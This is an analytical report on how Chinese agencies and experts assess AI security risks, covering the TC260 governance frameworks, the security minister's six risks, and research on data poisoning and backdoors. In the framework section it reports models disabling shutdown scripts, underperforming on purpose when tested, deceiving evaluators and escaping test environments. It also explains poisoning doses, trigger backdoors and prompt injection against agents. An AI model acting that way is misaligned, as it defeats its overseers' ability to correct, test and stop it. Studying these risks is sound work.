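# Chinese assessments of the cybersecurity risks of AI systems and their consequences for national and international security

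## Who assesses AI security in China, and what the terms mean

Chinese assessments of AI and cybersecurity cover attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the consequences of both for the security of China and other states. They come from party and state bodies, research institutes, universities and security companies, and range from binding rules to posts on WeChat, the country's main messaging service. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, warned the public about AI in November 2023. By September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) had issued the third yearly version of its framework of AI risks.

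### The basic attacks

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output fits the data. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the model by planting false or malicious material in the data it will learn from. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also counts it as poisoning when an attacker tampers with the documents, web pages or stored memories that an already trained model reads before it answers.

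A backdoor is a hidden function that stays inactive until someone triggers it, for instance with a chosen phrase. It can be in a chip, in ordinary software or in a model's weights. Prompt injection is easier because the attacker does not need access to the model. The attacker hides instructions in text that the system will process, and the system may follow them against its user's interests because it receives instructions and other text through the same channel. A chatbot will then give a bad answer, while an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts and other programs, may let the attacker steal a file.

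AI can also help an attacker against ordinary targets. The most valuable thing it could find is a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Governments worry most about attacks on critical information infrastructure, meaning the networks behind power, finance and transport, whose failure would endanger the state or the public. How far such abilities spread depends partly on how developers release their models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and alter it, including its safeguards. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can pass on abilities even when the original model's weights stay secret.

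Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, can happen without an attacker. An English speaker would probably call it a safety problem and call a backdoor a security problem, but Chinese uses the same word for safety and security.

### Anquan: safety, security or both

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", and the translator's choice can change how a passage reads. One example is a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), a translation from Stanford University, says people have long been "very concerned about the security issues and ethical implications of AI", and its first example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov invented those laws to stop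 fictional robots from hurting people. Translated as "safety issues", the passage would make a familiar point about dangerous machines, whereas "security issues" leads readers to look for a hacker or a foreign power.

English translations render *anquan* as both "safety" and "security", even in official documents. The cover of Framework 3.0 has "Safety" in the English title and "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law firm's note on the first version, has "Security" where the official title has "Safety". For a national standard on chatbots and similar services, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the drafters used "security requirements" in English, but translators at Georgetown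 University preferred "safety" on the ground that the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) treated the change as a possible narrowing of focus. A Chinese text that used *anquan* for both names would not show the change.

### Political security

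National security is also *anquan*, and Chinese doctrine defines it broadly. Xi Jinping's "holistic approach to national security" covers the economy, technology, culture and the internet as well as borders and armies. According to a 2025 government white paper, the approach aims above all to keep the people secure and takes its direction from national interests, but its "fundamental task", in the English wording of the state newspaper China Daily, is political security. Political security, which the doctrine treats as the foundation for everything else, means the security of Communist Party rule, the political system and official ideology.

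The annexes to the generative AI standard apply this ordering to AI companies. They list 31 risks in training data and output, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Discrimination, trade secrets and privacy come further down. The first group of eight risks also includes terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". The recommended keyword filter has at least 200 entries for each risk in this group, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. Providers must also inspect their models for backdoors and monitor inputs for injection attacks, though the clauses on these duties set no numerical threshold. A chatbot can criticise the Party without any accident or break-in, so neither "safety" nor "security" really fits the first risk on the list.

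Analysts disagree about how much of Chinese "AI safety" is political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western researchers have mistaken a shared vocabulary for shared concerns. Its researcher asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes; two returned stock praise of government policy and named no programme. One question to three models is weak evidence, but the sample questions sold alongside the standard also support this reading, since they class some advocacy of human rights as a threat to state power. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, are more inclined to see real Chinese concern about other dangers. They point out that the 2025 version of TC260's framework dealt with criminals' use of open-weight models, knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction,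 and loss of human control. Yet they too call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The two readings are compatible if binding rules are distinguished from non-binding texts, since political content dominates what companies must do and the wider dangers appear mostly in the non-binding texts.

### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI services open to the public. Under a second name, it is also the Party office that serves as the staff of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Companies read its texts closely because they must file their models with it before launch. The CAC's *习近平总书记关于网络强国的重要思想概论* (2023), an official handbook of Xi's ideas on China as a cyber power, argues that cybersecurity depends on the government seeing more of private companies' data on threats and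 incidents. This gives the agency a stake in the subject, because a graver threat strengthens its case for access to that data.

TC260 writes the technical standards under the CAC's guidance. In March 2026 it set up a working group for AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China, from the research organisation Concordia AI, lists the group's leaders. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed centre that builds and tests models. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information technology. So when a standard, a CNCERT notice and a CAICT report agree, they may reflect the shared opinion of one circle of people rather than three independent findings.

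CNCERT, which also sits under the CAC, publishes technical warnings. These are among the easier Chinese claims to check, because other engineers can look for a named flaw in a named program. In March 2026 it warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw, an AI agent then spreading fast in China, leak its users' data. A week later the MSS published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a joking reference to the program's lobster mascot, in which it drew attention to the agent's use in spreading misinformation. Of the dangers the two bodies raised about the software, the MSS chose the one closer to political security. As an intelligence service, it also rarely publishes the evidence behind its warnings, and part of its job is to encourage public vigilance against foreign enemies.

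The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and investigates cybercrime. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry whose products it warns about. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, which flagged risks in OpenClaw a month before CNCERT did, and it oversees CAICT. That institute tests AI models against its own benchmark but has usually published the results without naming the products, so outsiders can learn that a problem is common but not which products have it. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, argues that AI is harder to test and defend than ordinary networks or data, and proposes an action framework that it says industry urgently needs.

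Chinese universities influence policy without having formal authority over it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main channels for policy ideas in China and frequent advisers to senior leaders. It also notes that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national aims. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy works mainly on diplomacy and crisis management. *Can Internet Governance Ensure Multilateralism?* (Zhu, 2023), by one of the center's experts, cites the risks of generative AI to argue for global rules with wide international participation. Beijing holds the same position, so the argument, even if correct, is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in private.

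Security companies such as Qi An Xin and 360 see intrusions at their customers that no ministry may have noticed, and they sell products to counter them. At a 2023 industry conference with the theme "security as a service", the conference's honorary chairman said that traditional defences urgently needed an upgrade, according to 马's *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕,业内大咖谈AI时代"数字安全格局"* (2023). The companies also help write the requirements, and both 360 and its competitor Topsec helped draft the generative AI standard. In September 2026, an official of the industry's alliance told state television that the alliance could bring security vendors and their customers together to draft industry and even national standards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website.

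### How much weight a text carries

| Kind of text | Usual issuer | Force | Interest to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | The Party's political priorities |
| Departmental rule | CAC, often jointly with ministries | Binding, below a law | Each ministry's share of authority |
| National standard | State standards agencies, from TC260 drafts | Often voluntary in form, but regulators may rely on it | Drafters that must comply, or that sell compliance |
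| Framework or practice guide | TC260 or its secretariat | Guidance only | Drafters' hopes for later rules |
| Signed article | A minister or senior official | Political signal | The case for the author's own ministry |
| Public warning | MSS, CNCERT, the industry ministry | Advice | Institutional visibility; evidence may be secret |
| Expert opinion or company report | Universities, institutes, firms | None | Access, funding or sales |

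The line between binding rules and recommended standards is less clear in practice than in a table. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which are binding but, as ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* observes, rather abstract. For example, they call for "effective measures" to make output more accurate but don't define them. The 2025 standard, GB/T 45654, supplies the numbers. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing of models, and a company that ignores it takes a risk with the regulator.

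Framework documents can gain force in the same way. Four months after the first version of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards much faster than the United States does. In a state television interview carried by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law scholar Wen Yuheng said that the 2026 version is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. Practice guides carry less weight, and in the preface to TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI, the committee's secretariat describes the series as a way to publicise standards and help people apply them.

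Praise for these documents in the Chinese press may come from institutions that helped draft them. In the China National Radio report on Framework 3.0, a specialist from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies called China's approach a practical reference for AI governance worldwide. An official from a CAC support centre described shortcomings in current compliance work, such as the lack of regular expert tests for poisoned training data and for backdoors in open-source components. Both institutions helped draft the framework, according to the official notice published by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

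### From 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the CAC's official journal that vulnerable infrastructure was China's "biggest hidden risk", according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. He was mainly concerned with finance, energy, communications and transport, and discussed AI chiefly as a tool of "cognitive warfare", the attempt to sway what a population believes. Two months later his ministry published an article on AI, in which it said the technology "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future", as quoted in Cai's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*. The ministry listed dangers ranging from data theft and cyberattacks to economic and military security, and also data poisoning, according to Global Times' *Chinese authority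 warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023). Akin's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises the ministry's remedies as better laws, global governance and a modernised national security system. TC260 issued its first framework in 2024, and early in 2025 one of China's seven most senior leaders warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to AI Safety in China. The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 brought the security of AI agents to the general public's attention, and a newspaper report on CNCERT's warning was shared more than 100,000 times on WeChat. In September 2026 TC260 published Framework 3.0, with a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents. Chen also wrote about AI again in an essay that year.

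## How official documents classify the risks

Framework 3.0 is non-binding guidance, but TC260 reuses its categories in draft standards. Framework 3.0 calls its method "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance". It lists the risks, gives technical countermeasures for each class, and then proposes wider measures such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision. Separate guidelines address developers, deployers, operators and users of AI systems. Three appendices cover grading, AI agents and the principles of trustworthy AI.

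TC260 bases its three classes of risk on three descriptions of AI. As a product of information technology, AI has flaws of its own, which TC260 calls inherent risks. As a tool, it can be used wrongly by mistake or on purpose, which creates application risks. As a technology that imitates and extends human intelligence, it may change social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and may even escape human control. The official English text calls this third class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, although the Chinese term is the same.

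### Flaws in the technology

The inherent class has 17 entries, divided among models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. The entries on models begin with hallucination, the production of false or invented content. TC260 attributes this to the statistical method itself, because a model that fits limited data to a complicated world can't be completely reliable in its judgements. Weak safeguards come next, and TC260 criticises both closed and open-weight releases. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't repair every copy. The next entries cover injection attacks and backdoors.

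The last entry on models covers unintended behaviour. A model pursuing a goal may take permissions it wasn't given, bypass protections, deceive its evaluators or refuse instructions. A box in the text gives examples from "industry reports". Some models disabled a shutdown script and kept working, some deliberately performed worse after detecting a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 doesn't name the models or the reports, so readers can't check these cases from the framework alone.

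TC260 classifies opaque reasoning, bias, and fragility in unfamiliar or hostile conditions as algorithm risks. Opaque reasoning is a security problem because engineers may be unable to find the cause of a failure or establish who is responsible for it.

The data category has the most entries, seven, and only poisoning always requires an attacker. Several of the others involve poor data management, such as careless labelling or missing records of where the training data came from. Another entry covers synthetic data, which computers generate to supplement real examples. If developers mix it into the training set without checking it, rare cases gradually disappear, existing errors build up, and the model reflects the real world less accurately. Someone may also be able to infer the sensitive records from which the synthetic data was generated.

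Flaws in chips, or in the platforms that distribute computing work, can let an intruder steal a model's weights or hijack a training run. TC260 groups these flaws with the risk that foreign governments will cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Grouping export bans with technical flaws suggests that policy as well as engineering shaped the list.

### Harm in use and harm to society

The application class starts with AI agents, whose permissions, planning, tools and memory can each go wrong. It then covers embodied AI, which senses and acts through a machine such as a robot or a vehicle. Glare, a blocked view or a false signal can distort what the machine perceives, and a hallucination or a faulty control program can then turn the error into an injury or a stopped production line. Nursing and companion robots add the risks of emotional dependence and manipulation. The entry on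 groups of machines is the most relevant to national infrastructure, because a single broken or compromised unit in a warehouse or a road network may cause others to fail. Another group of entries covers AI's effect on cybersecurity, including attacks that an agent starts without orders.

TC260 created the derivative class of risks for version 2.0 of the framework, in 2025. The class covered lost jobs, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education and innovation, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 foresaw "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" and feared that people who rely on AI would lose the capacity for independent study and research. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging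 AI Risks* also lists AI self-awareness, carbon emissions and deepfakes among the risks in version 2.0.

The classes overlap. TC260 counts a model that deceives its evaluators as an inherent risk, an agent that attacks a computer system on its own initiative as an application risk, and the loss of human control as a derivative risk, but a single incident could involve all three. An agent's corrupted memory is listed both as poisoned data and as a fault of the agent. This repetition helps engineers see at which stage they might step in, but it also makes the number of entries for a danger a poor guide to how seriously the drafters take it.

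### From a risk to a grade

Because few companies could guard equally against every risk on such a list, TC260 wants risks graded by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, among other dimensions, with countermeasures matched to the grade. Scenario roughly means where the system works and what depends on it, level of intelligence means how much it can do without a person, and scale means how many people or other systems it reaches.

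Version 2.0 introduced these factors together with five levels of risk, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters left each sector's regulators to work out the details for their own field.

TC260 has since drafted a national standard to supply a common method. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to join the drafting, and it published the draft for comment on 15 July 2026. According to the business publication China Briefing, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its scenario, capabilities and task (generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously). The grade then depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. There are again five levels, and the whole application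 receives the strictest grade that applies. An appendix lists the risks in five domains: computer systems, information, the physical world, human cognition (together with derivative risks) and ethics.

Unlike the framework, the draft doesn't include scale of use in its headings for classification, though a failure in a widely used system would presumably do more damage and so count as more severe. Likelihood is harder to deal with, because engineers can estimate from past failures how often a component will break down, but an attacker chooses the moment and the weak point. Hackers may overlook a flaw for years and then exploit it widely in the week after someone publishes it.

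### An example from the power grid

Suppose a provincial grid company installs an AI system to forecast demand and advise the control room on which power plants and lines to use. A year later, the company connects the system to the switches so that it can act by itself.

The risks of an AI system in a power grid can be classified as inherent, application or derivative. Among the inherent risks, false weather or meter data could corrupt the forecast, and a flaw in an open-source component could let an intruder in. The application risks grow once the system controls switches, because anyone who steals its credentials can then operate the switches too. The derivative risks include a long blackout that could disturb public order, and the chance that operators might be unable to take back control.

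The grade would start high on two of the three factors, because electricity is critical infrastructure and the system serves a whole province. The third factor, the level of intelligence, changes after a year, when the system goes from advising operators to working the switches itself. While it only advises, a bad forecast does harm only if an operator acts on it, so the company might reasonably argue for a middling grade. Once it works the switches, the same error could cut off a city's power before anyone notices. If the company then rates the risk to the physical world as major, the draft standard requires a grade of "major" for the whole application, even if the company rates the risk to information as low.

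A higher grade should bring stricter countermeasures. Checks on data and components, with regular tests, might be enough for the advisory system. The autonomous system would need more. The principles in version 2.0, for example, have people keep the final decision at critical stages and let them use "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, in the wording Sheehan and Singer quote. An emergency stop is more complicated in a power grid than in a chatbot because generation and consumption have to balance from second to second, so the company would also need staff or older software ready to take over at once.

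Grading also gives companies a reason to design for a lower level. China Briefing says companies that understand the grading logic early can shape a product, its scope and its human oversight around a target tier. The grid company might employ someone to approve every switching order. If that person has three seconds for each decision and approves them all, the grade may fall while the danger stays much the same. To detect this, a regulator would have to watch the control room at work. In July 2026 TC260 was also seeking participants to draft security documents for AI in finance, healthcare and broadcasting, but China Briefing mentions no such call for electricity.

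### Three versions in three years

TC260 published the first version of its framework on 9 September 2024. According to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), its purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic programme on AI, and to build consensus among governments, companies and others. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) cites a year of rapid change that had brought both opportunities and growing risks as the reason for version 2.0.

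| Version | Risk classes | Main additions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Inherent, application | First list of risks; the idea of grading AI systems; advice for each kind of stakeholder | Carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | Inherent, application, derivative | Grading factors and five levels; open-weight models; knowledge useful for weapons; principles of trustworthy AI; advice for each stage of a system's life | Rapid change in AI, with new opportunities and growing risks |
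| 3.0 (September 2026) | Inherent, application, derivative | Separate headings for agents and embodied AI; an appendix on managing the risks of agents | AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks |

The preface to version 3.0 expands on the last of these reasons. Models have become better at long tasks, long memory and complex reasoning, and products such as personal assistants and phones with built-in agents have brought these abilities to ordinary users. TC260 warns that, as a result, cyberattacks are becoming more automated and larger in scale, and security problems that used to stay in cyberspace now spread to the physical world. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, similarly argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that people in the earlier internet era projected real-world practices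 onto virtual space, while agents now act in virtual space with effects in the real world.

The document also raises a more speculative concern, that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of this development go beyond what humans can foresee and control. It states the tendency as a fact without citing evidence, but leaves open whether humans will lose control.

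That concern already appeared in version 2.0, which introduced a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily (2025). The laboratory's director now chairs TC260's working group on AI, so Wang is not a complete outsider. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. In version 3.0, the same principle identifies agents that escape control as a prominent risk, and TC260 calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks from AI.

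### Practical force and gaps

Wen described the framework as a yardstick for regulators, but he also sees a commercial reason for companies to follow it, since doing so may win their users' trust. In a part of his interview that the Chinese-language site 华侨网 reposted, he argues for stricter safety requirements where developers discover a high risk and lighter ones where the risk is low.

Such a system depends on good risk measurement, and officials admit that current practice falls short. Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC support centre, told state television that models' safeguards lacked regular professional testing, in addition to the missing tests for poisoned data and backdoors. He also saw weaknesses in both the rules and the technical tools where AI risks overlap with data security and the protection of personal information. In the same report on 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of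 Cyberspace Studies described an assessment system that combines companies' own evaluations, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Li was describing how the system should work, so his account differs from Wang's more in tone than in substance.

Earlier versions suggest that parts of the framework will become binding. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the standards TC260 planned after version 1.0, on labelling AI-generated content, have already taken effect. They also concluded that the framework's main audience was domestic, although its official English translation could suggest a diplomatic purpose. They based this partly on TC260's decision to release version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations a week later. Version 3.0 was also released during Cybersecurity Week.

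State-owned enterprises may write the planned grading standard into their tenders before any law requires it, according to China Briefing. State-owned companies run most of China's electricity network, so the grid company in the example would then have a practical reason to grade its system. However, Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. TC260 itself calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority", so a lenient regulator could cite the framework as easily as a strict one.

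### The state security minister's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, Chen Yixin published his essay on AI in a journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The minister of state security set out six risks, in this order:

1. AI affects political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, stir up antagonism and wage "cognitive warfare" against China.
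2. AI transforms cyberattack and defence, with serious risks for critical information infrastructure. Chen treats two recent American models as a turning point.
3. AI makes it easier to steal and leak secrets. Foreign intelligence services use it to collect data and build profiles of people, while careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also mentions "lobster" agents such as OpenClaw, whose users may lose control of their devices and data.
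4. Monopoly makes technological development more unequal. Certain countries use sanctions lists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source products to hold others back.
5. AI strains the governance of society. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, the misuse of personal information and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible have outpaced laws and ethical rules.
6. AI changes the nature of warfare. The side whose algorithms perceive, judge and strike more precisely gains the initiative, and Chen points to the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

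Political security comes first in the list, as it does in the Party's wider security doctrine, and foreign coverage followed that emphasis, as in Business Standard's headline *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Yet the list is much broader than Chen's 2023 essay, which presented AI mainly as a tool for influencing opinion. Three years later, the list also covers the use of AI to break into infrastructure, spy and fight wars.

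Chen supports the first item by citing more than 500 million AI users in China by June 2026 and more than 140 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) processed a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could read, so much of the traffic presumably comes from companies' software and agents. The figures indicate how many people and programs a hostile campaign could reach, but they don't measure how many campaigns there have been. Chen also describes a large-scale outflow of data through foreign AI products, but the summary of his list published by the financial news service Gelonghui gives no number or named case.

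Chen, the minister, usually starts from an adversary, and a hostile or foreign actor appears in each of his first four risks. The committee, TC260, usually starts from a component that might fail and asks what a developer or operator should do about it. This difference partly reflects their jobs, since a committee can tell companies to keep records of their training data but has no authority over foreign intelligence services. It also reflects their interests, because adversaries help justify a security ministry, while technical defects help justify standards and tests. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control risks.

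Chen's six headings include warfare but not loss of control. TC260's framework discusses loss of control in its preface, principles and classification, and it has no chapter on military use.

Chen's essay and the framework both say that AI is making cyberattacks easier, that agents can expose their users, and that foreign restrictions on technology are a security risk. The two texts aren't fully independent, since the CAC guided the drafting of the framework and runs the journal that published Chen's essay. The CAC had listed five AI risks on 1 September, according to China News Service's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

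Chen and TC260 both list data poisoning, but they describe different consequences. Chen mentions it under the governance of society and says it can amplify existing prejudice. TC260 treats it as an attack that makes a model's output less accurate and less reliable, which could matter much more than bias in a control room.

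## Poisoned data, hidden backdoors and manipulated models

On 5 August 2025 the MSS posted an article on WeChat about training data polluted by false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). It also warned of "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training data for the next and the errors compound. The results could include manipulated financial markets, public panic and fatal medical mistakes.

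Not all data pollution requires an attacker. Dong Jiwei, who runs an AI research institute at the company Tongdun, told the official science and technology newspaper 科技日报 (2025) that pollution may come from deliberate poisoning or from collecting and processing data without strict rules and checks. "Biased viewpoints" are a third possibility. Nobody planted this content, and it may not be factually wrong, but the state objects to it. Lan (2025), writing in the state magazine Beijing Review, defines data poisoning to include failing to find and delete harmful information, so a company could poison its own model through carelessness.

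The ministry proposed remedies that would apply to all three: stricter supervision of data sources under existing laws, risk assessments, and systematic data cleaning. An English version of the article in the Vientiane Times (2025) also mentions a system for classifying and grading AI data, meant to stop pollution at the source.

### Where the ministry's figures come from

To show how little polluted data can cause harm, the ministry cited research in which 0.01% false text in the training data increased harmful output by 11.2%. 科技日报 added that even 0.001% raised it by 7.2%. The coverage attributes both figures only to "research", but they almost certainly come from a New York University (NYU) experiment on medical models. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues published it in Nature Medicine in 2025, according to the citation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning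 attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ.

The NYU team started with The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers use for training. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, had the model GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. The resulting models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects. The team then used false claims about vaccines to look for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost from the technology site Ars Technica, more than 10% of the answers contained wrong information at 0.01% misinformation, and more than 7% did at 0.001%. The Chinese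 coverage gives the same percentages of misinformation and nearly the same results.

However, the Chinese texts describe an increase, while the American reports describe a share of all answers. If a clean model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, an increase of 11.2% could raise that figure to about 5.6%, or to 16.2% if the increase is in percentage points. The NYU researchers, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, give an increase of 4.8% for a dose of 0.001%, which is lower than the 7.2% in 科技日报. The two numbers may come from different runs or different ways of counting. The study still supports the ministry's general point that very small doses matter, but the 11.2% figure cannot be applied to other models.

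The ministry also generalised from planted vaccine misinformation to "false text" of any kind. If that were literally true, every commercial model would have passed the threshold long ago, because far more than 0.01% of the internet is false. The ministry's concern about ordinary bad data is reasonable, since the NYU researchers acknowledged a risk of "incidental" poisoning from misinformation already online, but the figures measure the effect of an attack.

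The poisoned NYU models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. This is more worrying than the percentages, because a hospital relying on those scores would not have noticed the poisoning. Better prompts and further training didn't repair the models, but the researchers caught a high proportion of the misinformation by checking medical phrases in the output against a validated database of biomedical facts. This suggests that the ministry's focus on cleaning data is too narrow, at least for medicine.

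Other figures that Chinese experts use are harder to check. Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Zou of a study in which 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73%. Guan Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cites research in which polluting 2% to 3% of the data could make a system mistake wolves for sheep, according to China Youth Daily's *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (2026). Readers can't compare the two figures without knowing the size of the dataset, because Zhang gives a number of records and Guan gives a share of the data.

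### Number or share

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be safer, because even a small percentage of their training data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in what UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls the largest study of data poisoning to date.

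For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the models write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already means visibly worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

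The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. The table shows how many such documents an attacker would need for the same training set under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Poisoned tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in earlier research | 260 million | about 155,000 |
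| 0.01%, the MSS's figure | 26 million | about 15,500 |
| 0.001%, the lower figure in 科技日报 | 2.6 million | about 1,550 |
| Fixed number, as Souly and colleagues found | 420,000 | 250 |

The gap widens as the training set grows. Zhang Xi mentions that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, and that no company could afford to inspect that much by hand. About 880,000 documents would make up 0.01% of that training set. If the fixed number still held, 250 documents would be enough, but DeepSeek-V3's training set is 57 times larger than the largest in the experiment.

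The NYU researchers had calculated the number of poisoned articles as a share of the training data. They put the cost of their attack at US$5 for 2,000 articles in a set of 100 billion tokens, and at under US$100 for 40,000 articles in a set of two trillion. The British and American result doesn't necessarily overturn this estimate, because the attacks differ. Accurate text about vaccines in the training data counteracts a false claim about them, whereas a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so no other text counteracts it. This may explain why the amount of clean data mattered so little for the trigger.

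Souly and colleagues checked their result in two other ways. They continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. One model learned to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

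Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the team didn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as sabotaging a task in certain circumstances. It also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that commercial developers add later. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The result is therefore strong evidence about how many documents it takes to plant a simple trigger, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could control a finished product.

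### Hidden triggers and altered weights

To plant a backdoor through data, an attacker needs to publish web pages that a developer will collect, or to infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning examples. Changing the weights directly is more precise but requires access to the files, which an intruder might get by breaking into the developer's computers. Someone could also alter an open-weight model and offer the copy for download. A user can detect a swapped file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the developer published, but this doesn't help if the developer's own version is poisoned.

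In both cases, a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase is unlikely to type it by chance. The official newspaper People's Daily treats these triggers as a form of poisoning in its commentary *治理"AI污染"要防管结合* (2026), while TC260's framework lists them under attacks on models, next to direct tampering with weights. Guan adds that backdoors could also enter through the free frameworks and third-party libraries that many teams build on. Nobody guarantees the reliability of these tools, and a backdoor in one could affect every model that depends on it.

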